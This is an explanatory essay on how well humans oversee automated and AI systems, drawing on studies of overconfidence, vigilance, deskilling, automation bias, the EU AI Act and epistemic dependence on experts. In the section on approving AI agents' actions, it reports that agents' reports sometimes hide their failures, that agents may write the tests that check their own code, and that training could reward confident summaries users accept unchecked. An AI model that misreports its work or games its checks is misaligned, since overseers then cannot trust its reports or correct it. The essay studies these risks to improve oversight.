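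*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) more directly compared how well people thought they understood something with how well they actually did. The study assigned 85 participants, mostly students, to one of four chatbots and gave them an academic concept to learn and a puzzle about weighing coins. Participants rated their understanding and then answered an open question, which a researcher marked. Those with a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Participants judged their understanding most accurately with a chatbot that made them explain its answers back in their own words, though this took more effort. They learned the most with one that gave hints before solutions. With only about 21 people per chatbot, the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

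People credit both themselves and the AI for what it tells them. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), advice from an AI made participants more confident in their answers and in the AI. Their extra confidence in themselves did not carry over to other problems.

People can have a similar illusion about the AI system itself. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people read explanations of how a model made its decisions. They felt they understood the model, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that when people read explanations of an AI's decisions written by a language model, they felt they understood the decisions better and trusted the AI more. Their greater sense of understanding seemed to account for much of the extra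 trust. Both results came from people's own ratings, which can't establish whether the extra trust was deserved.

The form of an explanation affects whether it misleads. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers were right. Those who knew something about a problem but were unsure they could solve it accepted more wrong answers with a short summary of the AI's reasoning than with the other kinds of explanation. Arguments for and against the answer worked best for this group. Many overseers also know enough to follow a summary but too little to spot what is wrong with it.

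Some of the broader claims about AI and self-knowledge are arguments not backed by measurements. Kim, Yu and Yi (2026), in *The LLM Fallacy*, argue that people treat polished AI output as evidence of their own ability because they cannot see where their contribution ends. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as answers become easier to get. Both claims are plausible, but the experiments so far are too short to show the effects of years of use.

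### Asking for help at the right moment

Suppose an overseer calls a specialist whenever she rates her understanding of a problem below 4 out of 7. If she always overrates herself by one point, her employer can correct for this by raising the limit to 5. That won't work if her error varies. She may be accurate about problems she has worked through herself but overrate herself by three points when an AI system has explained the problem fluently. With the limit at 5, she calls for help she doesn't need on a familiar problem she understands at level 4, and signs off alone on one the AI explained, which she understands at level 2 but rates at 5.

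Wilson cites research suggesting that the illusion of understanding may also lead people to decline expert advice. As automation takes over the work, overseers may lose understanding without noticing. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students who had practised with unrestricted AI did worse in an unaided exam and did not recognise the decline.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an overseer must keep enough understanding to check a system's output, reconstruct its reasoning when something goes wrong, and recognise when to stop and refer the matter to someone else. They expect oversight to fail abruptly once understanding drops below some minimum. This is also an argument rather than an empirical finding, and nobody has measured where the minimum lies. If it exists, the illusion of explanatory depth would make it hard for overseers to notice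 that they had fallen below it.

### Whether explaining the system corrects the error

An obvious remedy is to make overseers explain the system before they approve anything. The students who had to explain a chatbot's answers back to it judged their own understanding most accurately. Failed explanations may also make people more willing to defer to specialists. In an earlier study that Meyers and colleagues describe, people who had tried to explain an economic issue changed their opinions more after learning what economists thought than after learning that the public held the same view. Trying to explain how a helicopter takes off had the same effect.

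The effect on people's opinions is less dependable. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013) reported that explaining how a policy works made people's views more moderate, whereas listing reasons for their views did not. Crawford and Ruscio tried to replicate the moderating effect three times in 2021 and failed. In *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (2023), people who first had to explain a policy changed their position less after a persuasive message than people who had not. Political loyalties may account for some of this, and an engineer has less reason to feel loyal to a theory about a pump, but one who has publicly defended a design might react the same way.

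None of these experiments tested people who oversee a working technical system, but the results suggest that asking an overseer for a single explanation before she approves something would be an imprecise way to correct overconfidence. It may lower her confidence about things she understands well and lead her to ask specialists unnecessary questions. The speedometer result shows that it can also occasionally raise confidence. Wilson found that some of the effect of explaining remained after a week.

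The explanation becomes more useful if a specialist marks it, because the overseer then learns what she got wrong. Chromik's experiment suggests another check, in which an organisation takes cases the system has already handled, hides the results, and asks the overseer to predict them. An overseer who rates her understanding at 6 but predicts no better than a newcomer should call the specialists more often. The cases should include some unusual ones, since anyone can predict the usual results of a system that nearly always does the same thing.

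## What happens when one person watches an automated system

An overseer who knows the limits of her understanding can still fail to notice when a system goes wrong. Suppose she works in the control room of a waterworks where software sets the chlorine dose. A sensor starts to read too low, so the software adds more chlorine than the water needs. The chlorine reading on her screen stays normal because the software adjusts the dose to keep it there, and the only clue is that the plant is using chlorine faster than usual.

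To stop the overdose, she has to attend to the right display, detect that consumption is odd, diagnose a faulty sensor, decide to overrule the software, and set the right dose by hand before the water leaves the plant. If she had a 90 per cent chance of completing each step after completing the ones before it, she would complete all five only 59 per cent of the time. The steps fail for different reasons. A louder alarm would help her notice the problem, but it would not help her diagnose the faulty sensor.

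### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, radar operators searching for submarines missed echoes during long watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the task in a laboratory and published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Each participant sat alone for two hours and watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small jumps, once a second. Twelve times every half-hour the pointer jumped twice as far as usual, and the participant had to press a key. Participants missed roughly 15 per cent of these double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter or more in each later half-hour.

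Psychologists have since debated how much of this decline comes from fading attention, because someone who learns that signals are rare may also want stronger evidence before pressing the key. Mackworth found that performance held up when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. But his signals came every two and a half minutes on average, far more often than most automated systems fail seriously.

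Oversight can become tedious even when the workload is light. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer used the comments to update the assistant only once.

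The researchers then altered the tutors' software. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and tutors liked being able to share examples, but they still doubted that their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can give overseers a sense of impact if they never see the results of their work. Eight tutors are too few for statistical tests, so the study is mainly useful as a description of the work.

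### The tasks that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with the rest. The operator also has to watch the automatic equipment and take over when it fails, which tends to happen in unusual conditions that the designers did not foresee.

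An operator who watches an automated system gets less practice at running it. At a waterworks, setting the chemical dose by hand every day teaches an operator how long a change takes to show up downstream. If she does it only twice a year, she may see no effect after ten minutes, add more, and overshoot. She must also first find out what state the plant is in, which she would already know if she had been running it herself.

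Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene least often. She warned that early results could mislead, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, and their successors would not have that experience. She also saw a problem with asking people to check a computer that an employer had installed because it made better decisions than they did.

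### Whether doctors lose skill when AI helps them

If Bainbridge is right, people who work with automation should get worse at working without it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the system was on. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a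 fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This observational study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were therefore busier and may have been seeing patients with fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking and no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI.

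Another of their results makes it more plausible that the patients differed between the two periods. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Randomised trials have usually found that AI raises the rate, by about 8 percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because exposure to AI had already worsened the unassisted examinations used for comparison. But rates would also have been low both with and without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

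A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. Their rate after its removal was 36.3 per cent, which was no better than before AI once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

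The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian measure would also miss a decline in finding very small polyps. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors included a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

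If AI caused the Polish fall, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time in which to forget a skill practised for that long. They may instead have searched less actively after getting used to a machine searching for them. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

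### Deciding whether to overrule the machine

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert, when other evidence should have led to a different decision. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) showed both forms in students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Students with an automated aid responded to 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the gauges responded to 97 per cent of those events. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about two-thirds of the time.

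Doctors make similar mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of clinicians using AI, reports that people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI was wrong or missed a cancer. In one trial, wrong AI advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez cautions that this evidence comes from single studies or weakly designed ones, and that AI support has improved detection in larger trials. A hospital could therefore benefit from AI overall while its doctors still overlook the AI's mistakes.

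*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment on whether experts correct a mistake less readily when they think a machine made it. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers each reviewed one student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an algorithm had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

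When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought it came from AI ended up 1.6 points away. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and regions, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the 5 was too generous, both groups were further from the fair mark, and the label made no significant difference. That estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.3 points in either direction.

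Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh marks stand because they thought the algorithm was competent. This is doubtful, because the teachers answered the questions about competence after marking, and on average they rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague. The AI label also accounted for only a small part of the error. Even with an answer list and a single piece of work to review, teachers who believed that a colleague had set the original mark still gave marks well below the fair one.

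### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents carry out tasks with many steps, such as editing files or making purchases, and often ask the user for permission along the way, which makes the user an overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Spending two minutes on each of 200 requests would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, which could easily be more time than the agent saved.

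Each request can also be hard to judge. The user has to remember the agent's plan and what it has done so far, and foresee what the next action might damage. The agent's own reports may not help much, since they sometimes hide its failures.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed software developers who supervise coding agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the findings, experienced developers took shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became less familiar with the code, which made even simple faults hard to find and fix. Interviews cannot show how many faults developers missed because of these shortcuts. Trusting the tests is sensible if they are thorough, but an agent may have written them too.

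Frequent approvals can give a misleading impression of control. Faas and colleagues draw on Baum and Laux's distinction between a person whose approval the process needs to continue and one who stands outside the process and can correct it. On this view, a person who routinely approves everything is part of the process and provides no oversight.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if developers treat the approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, they may reward confident summaries that tired users accept without checking. Later agents would then produce more such summaries, and users would check even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

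Their remedies include grouping related changes into one review, having software check whatever needs no judgement, and asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Employers could also plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them. Planted errors are more informative than review times, since a reviewer who speeds up may be getting tired or improving. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance.

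One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent acts and asks them to authorise its actions. This difference is a good reason to expect overseeing agents to be harder. The evidence does not establish their broader claim that overseeing AI weakens the abilities needed for oversight. The two colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on skill loss, and the doctors in them were using AI as an aid to their own work, not supervising an agent.

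### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some for hiring and some for assessing students. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

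The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties for most high-risk systems. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply in December 2026.

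The article covers every step from monitoring a system to intervening in it, but a person who is able to oversee the system may still not do so. For example, knowing about automation bias gives little protection if doctors trained in AI literacy still follow wrong advice.

Ben Green made a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt an unreliable algorithm, point to the person who checks it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposed requiring agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works.

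Others reply that oversight can work if organisations design it properly. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers need enough knowledge of the system and the situation, the power to change what happens, enough self-control to stay attentive and act on what they see, and the right intentions. A waterworks operator who spots the overdose but doesn't have the password for manual control lacks only the power, so more training would not help her.

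*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that a single overseer is often not enough. In the paper's example, AI helps radiologists find bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist can correct the report on one patient. A system designer can look across many patients and may notice a gradual decline in accuracy that no radiologist could see in individual scans. A compliance officer can require the developer to retrain the system. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing an overseer does not count as success in itself.

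Gaube and colleagues agree with Green that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they cannot prevent. They also say that researchers do not yet know what makes oversight effective. The main disagreement is over what an organisation should do in the meantime. Green would require it to produce evidence that oversight works before it uses the system, and this seems the better rule where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse. Without that evidence, a well-documented oversight plan could itself give the false reassurance he describes.

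### Which limits an organisation can relieve

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI: limited attention and throughput, expertise-limited verification, biased and context-sensitive judgement, limited counterfactual reasoning, and plural and contested values. They consider both monitoring and the human judgements that developers use to train AI systems.

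Limited attention is a constraint on the individual, and it is the easiest constraint for an organisation to relieve. The organisation can add staff, reduce the number of decisions that need a person, or shorten watches, as Mackworth's results suggest. Adding staff stops working if the output of AI systems grows faster than the organisation can hire.

An individual also lacks the expertise to verify work in every field. An organisation can send a case to a specialist if someone there can tell which specialist the case needs. Sending it to a specialist doesn't work when no one anywhere can assess the work unaided.

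Biases in judgement vary partly from person to person, but many people share the same ones. For example, an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*). An organisation can keep a machine's answer from influencing two people by asking them to judge separately before either sees it, but this does not remove a bias they share.

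Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A waterworks operator who switches to manual dosing never sees what the software would have done next. Her employer can later replay the events on a simulator, which she could not do from the control room, but the replay will be wrong wherever the simulator is inaccurate.

Two careful overseers may reason well and agree on all the facts, yet disagree about whether a hiring system should give weight to a gap in someone's career, because their values differ. Although the disagreement will remain, an organisation can decide who settles such questions and let applicants appeal, so that the outcome does not depend on who is on duty.

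## How specialisation and trust let societies know more than anyone in them

An organisation that sends a case to a specialist usually has to trust the answer, because it would not need the specialist if its own staff could check the reasoning. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that this dependence should change our idea of what it means to know something.

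### A physics paper with 99 authors

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) used the example of a short physics paper with 99 authors about charmed particles, which exist only for a tiny fraction of a second. One of the authors, William Bugg, told him how they had done the work. Making equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford took about 50 person-years, and physicists spent perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups in different places then looked through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 events, and isolated 47 that involved charmed particles. One group of 40 people spent about 60 person-years on a third of the analysis.

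Many of the authors did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Even a gifted physicist who lived long enough to do all the work alone would have had no reason to try, since Bugg expected someone to find a better technique within three years.

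Hardwig describes the structure of such work with a chain of five people, here called Ann, Ben, Carol, David and Eve. Ann has established one fact and Ben another. Carol takes Ann's fact on trust and draws a conclusion from it. David combines Carol's conclusion with Ben's fact to reach the final result, and Eve reads about it. Nobody in the chain holds all the evidence, which raises the question of whether anyone knows the result.

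Hardwig rejects the answer that nobody knows the result, because most modern science would then not count as knowledge. He thinks this leaves two possibilities: either David and Eve know the result "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community of five knows it and no single member does. He leaves the choice to his readers, but suggests that community knowledge may be easier to accept because it preserves the old idea that whoever knows something must have the evidence for it.

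Several philosophers have developed the idea of community knowledge. *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge* (2014) argues that scientists depend on one another so heavily that only a collective can have the justification knowledge requires. Karin Knorr-Cetina, who observed physicists at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, went further and treated the experiment, including its instruments, as the knower. Jennifer Lackey objects that it would be irrational for a group to act on something none of its members knows.

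Faulkner (2018), in *Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge*, accepts collective knowledge but denies that it requires a collective knower. One of his examples is the navigation team of a US Navy ship, in which some men took bearings, another measured the depth, and a plotter marked the position on a chart. The plotter could give the captain a correct position as long as he followed the procedure, even if he believed that all the depth readings were wrong.

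Uygun Tunç (2023), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, distinguishes producing knowledge from having it. A physicist on a large team can judge whether the data support the conclusion. But she can judge only part of the evidence that the data are sound, such as the calibration of the instruments she works with, and she relies on colleagues to criticise the rest. On this view, the team produces the knowledge, and she can have it if the team's research and its criticism of that research are reliable.

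This last reply is the most useful to an overseer because it makes knowledge depend on how well the team checks its own work, which people can investigate. But it applies only to people with expertise in at least one of the fields involved, so a minister without that expertise who reads the result still has to trust someone else's word.

### Spreading people over rival methods

Specialisation also lets a community try several approaches at once. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked how scientists should divide themselves between rival methods, and whether they would end up divided that way if each chose the method that looked best.

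Suppose ten chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. Method A has a 0.6 chance of success, and method B has an independent 0.3 chance. Each method needs three chemists to reach its full chance, and with fewer it has no chance. If all ten choose A because it is better, the community succeeds with probability 0.6. If three of them work on B instead, A keeps its full chance, so both methods fail with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the community succeeds with probability 0.72.

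Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, in which case the chances add up to 0.9. He also considers methods whose chances rise gradually as more people join. In one version, n workers give a method a chance of p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the most the method could achieve and k measures how quickly extra workers help. If there are N workers in all, the best number to assign to method A is:

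n = (kN + ln p_A − ln p_B) / 2k

With 20 workers, k = 0.5 and the same maximum chances of 0.6 and 0.3, this gives 10.7, so the community does best with 11 workers on A and 9 on B, even though A is twice as promising. The case for splitting is weaker when there are few workers, when each extra worker makes little difference, or when B is much worse than A.

A chemist who only wants to use the method most likely to work has no reason to choose B, but Kitcher suggests that an ambitious one might. Suppose the chemists want a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. With all ten on A, each has a 6 per cent chance. One person who switches to B alone has no chance, because B needs three people. But if the head of a laboratory moves three people to B together, each of them has a 10 per cent chance, leaving aside cases in which both methods succeed. The seven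 still using A have about 8.6 per cent each. None of them gains by switching to B, where four people would have only 7.5 per cent each, so the self-interested chemists arrive at the division that is best for the community.

One of Kitcher's historical examples is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no force was strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did.

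The model assumes that scientists have a rough idea of each method's chances, can recognise a correct answer, and agree on what counts as success. Its conclusions are less secure when scientists apply several standards. For a public body testing a new system, the most doubtful assumption is that there is a prize. If all its testers use the best available test, they will miss whatever that test cannot detect. But a tester who tries a less promising method may get no reward, so a manager would have to assign someone to it.

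### Practices that work without anyone knowing why

Hardwig's physicists could have asked one another for reasons, but sometimes a community has valuable knowledge that nobody in it can explain. *Bad Beliefs* (Levy, 2022) describes the skills that the Inuit used to live in the Canadian Arctic. They made clothing from caribou skin, which insulates better than seal or polar bear fur. They had to take the skin at the right time of year, stretch, scrape and moisten it repeatedly, and cut it to hold heat while letting moisture out. Their footwear consisted of three different stockings inside two different boots. They also needed snow houses, special hunting tools and a way to make fires without wood.

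Many of these skills are of little use without the others, which makes it hard to see how one person could have discovered them all. Levy concludes that many people developed them over generations. In 1846 sea ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships in a part of the Arctic that local people regarded as rich in resources, and the whole crew died. Roald Amundsen later spent two winters in the same region with the help of the Netsilik Inuit.

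Even the Inuit could not easily recreate this knowledge once they had lost it. An epidemic in the 1820s seems to have killed many older members of one group, the Polar Inuit, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or snow houses. The group shrank for decades, until it relearned the skills from other Inuit around 1862.

Indigenous Americans who lived on maize cooked it with wood ash, lime or ground seashells. These alkalis release niacin, a vitamin, and so prevent pellagra, a disease that begins in the skin and can end in dementia and death. People who cooked maize this way often told visitors only that it was their custom. When maize became a staple in Italy, Spain and later the southern United States, people there developed pellagra, and researchers did not identify the cause until the 1910s. The custom had protected people without an explanation, but with one, the new growers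 would have known that they needed to add the alkali.

A 2019 experiment tested whether a device could improve in this way without anyone's understanding improving. The researchers gave French university students a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track and asked them to make it faster by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, then passed the last two designs, with their speeds, to the next student in the chain. After their tries, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

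The average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour on the first students' last tries to 145.7 on the fifth students' last tries. The maximum was about 154. Average scores on the prediction test barely changed, from 4.6 out of 10 for the first students to 4.5 for the fifth.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels improved no faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass lies. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both factors. Those whose theory covered one factor understood it better and the other worse, probably because they mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory.

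The students concentrated on designs that were likely to accelerate well, however, so they had some useful intuitions about the wheel from the start. They also learned the result of each try in about half a minute, whereas a bad diet can take months or years to make someone ill. Real technologies usually have far more than two features that matter, which makes them harder to understand but also harder to improve by small changes. The experiment is good evidence that a device can improve without its makers understanding it any better. It did not test what happens when conditions change and someone has to work out why a trusted design no longer works. A company whose system has run well for years may be in the same position as the fifth student, so the system's record is not evidence that anyone there can explain it.

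### Knowing whom to ask

People who cannot judge an answer can often judge who is likely to know it. In the 2010 paper discussed earlier, Keil also argued that science succeeds despite the gaps in each scientist's understanding because scientists learn when to defer to others. He looked for early signs of this ability in young children.

*Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2008) reports seven studies of how people come to group knowledge into fields like the natural and social sciences. Even five-year-olds could do this roughly, without having heard of the disciplines. For example, someone who can explain why a ball bounces probably knows more than most people about why ships float, but not necessarily about why prices rise. Adults use this sense of who knows what when they look for information and decide whom to believe.

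Relying on a specialist is less helpful for questions that cross several fields. Suppose an official has to decide whether her ministry should use an AI system to screen claims for a disability benefit. Whether the system treats claimants properly depends on computer science, statistics, benefit law, and what the clerks do with its recommendations. An expert in one of these, such as a computer scientist, may be as much a layperson in the others as she is.

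### Choosing between two experts

The official's problem gets harder if the experts disagree. Suppose the developer's engineer tells her that the system wrongly rejects 1 per cent of valid claims, and a university researcher says 5 per cent. Hardwig thought that when experts disagree, laypeople should normally suspend belief or, if they could not, accept that their choice had no rational basis. He made an exception for laypeople who could tell which expert was better.

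Goldman (2001) was more hopeful in *Experts*. He compares the layperson to a juror who did not see the crime and hears two witnesses contradict each other. The juror can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use in a similar way: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

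The official can listen to the two experts argue. Even if she cannot follow the statistics, she may notice that one answers every objection while the other changes the subject. This is weak evidence, because a practised speaker can seem to win with a bad case, and the engineer may have given the same presentation many times.

The official could also ask how many others agree with each expert. Goldman warns against just counting, since a hundred people who repeat one leader's opinion may add nothing to it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. Someone who chose carefully whom to follow provides some evidence about that person. Even so, the official should give more weight to two researchers who have run their own tests than to ten who have only read the developer's report.

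Relying on credentials means trusting whoever awards them. Hardwig points out that a patient who asks other doctors about a cardiologist is still relying on doctors. Credentials work fairly well in medicine, where the patient can find out who has a licence. A doctorate in machine learning is less informative here, because it certifies that someone can do research on such systems, but not that they know how disability claims go wrong.

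The official can investigate the experts' interests more easily. The engineer's employer wants the contract, and the researcher may gain attention by finding fault. Hardwig observes that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. But both experts may have something to gain, and an expert with a motive to mislead may still be right.

Track records are probably the most useful of the five, because a layperson can sometimes see whether a prediction came true without understanding how the expert made it. Anyone can check a predicted eclipse by watching the sky, for example. The official could have her staff assemble 1,000 old claims that they have confirmed were valid, and ask the engineer and the researcher to write down how many the system will reject. If it wrongly rejects 1 per cent of valid claims, it should reject about 10 of these,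 and if it rejects 5 per cent, about 50. She can then compare their predictions with the actual number without knowing any statistics.

The same test would help little if the experts disagreed about a disastrous error that occurs once in 100,000 claims, because 1,000 claims would have only about a 1 per cent chance of containing that error.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues, more pessimistically, that laypeople who try to settle such disputes will not reliably reach better justified judgements. That seems right for an official who can only read and listen, but it is too pessimistic when she can arrange a test and see the result herself. If no such test is possible, she can at least prefer a decision she could reverse if she found she had trusted the wrong person, such as a small trial instead of a national contract.

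### How well scientists check one another

All of this assumes that experts catch one another's mistakes. Journals rely on peer review, in which a few researchers read a manuscript before the editor decides whether to publish it. In one test, editors inserted eight errors into a paper and sent it to reviewers, according to an account in the medical journal BMJ quoted in Reasoning Lab's *Experts and Expertise*. A few reviewers commented on four or five of the errors, more found one or two, and many found none.

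Sara Schroter and colleagues reported a larger test in 2008. They sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors, and some reviewers received training between papers. On average, reviewers found about 2.6 of the errors in the first paper and 3 in the third, and the training made little difference.

Later checks suggest that many unreliable findings get published. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists, reported its attempts to repeat 100 published studies. Nearly all the originals had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36 per cent of the repetitions did, and their effects were on average about half as large. A similar project in cancer biology set out to repeat 193 experiments but completed only 50, partly because the published papers left out necessary details. When an original experiment had found an effect, the repetition typically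 found one 85 per cent smaller. A failed repetition does not prove that the original was wrong, since the second team may have made a mistake or worked in different conditions, but so many failures are hard to explain by those reasons alone.

Science can still correct itself, because people keep reading a paper after it has been reviewed. If each reader has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a given error, roughly the rate for Schroter's reviewers, two reviewers will both miss it 49 per cent of the time. If twenty more people later read the paper just as carefully, the chance that all of them miss it is less than 1 in 1,000. The real chance of a miss is higher, because readers with the same training tend to overlook the same things. But researchers who build on the result may also discover the error when their own experiments fail.

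Scientific correction works best for results that many people use. Hardwig notes that scientists seldom repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it seems wrong. A plausible but mistaken result that nobody builds on may never get a second look. Correction also fails when researchers do not share their data, when repeating the work costs too much, or when a whole field uses the same faulty method. Even when it works, it may take years. An official who must decide this month about a newly published evaluation of an AI system can rely on little beyond peer review.

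### When the source is an AI system

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) extends Hardwig's argument to AI systems that seek, evaluate and pass on information with little human supervision. People may increasingly depend on AI systems that in turn depend on other AI systems, and Marchal and colleagues worry that human review of this work could become obsolete. They want such systems to demonstrate their competence, make claims that people can test, and record where their information came from. They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected settings meant to help people keep their own abilities.

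*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) distinguishes between getting a true belief from a reliable source and understanding the reasons for it. A language model may be reliable, but Hila argues that it only passes on information whose reasons people have already worked out. Hila is concerned that if professionals accept its answers because they are usually right, they will lose the incentive to understand them, and their institution will gradually have fewer people who can explain or defend what it believes.

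AI systems now produce new results, notably in mathematics, as well as passing on what people have worked out. This makes the worry about institutions more serious. If nobody has checked a new result, there may be no person who understands the reasons for it, as there is when a model repeats a textbook. Hardwig held that a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. An AI system could take that role if it recorded its evidence in a form that others could examine. Without such a record, people at the other end of the chain can base their trust only on the system's reliability.

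Both papers are mainly philosophical arguments, and neither measures whether institutions are losing understanding. The colonoscopy studies did measure a skill, but their results conflicted on whether doctors lost any of it. AI may also improve the checking of research, because a program that looks for errors can read every paper in a field, including those no one else would reread.

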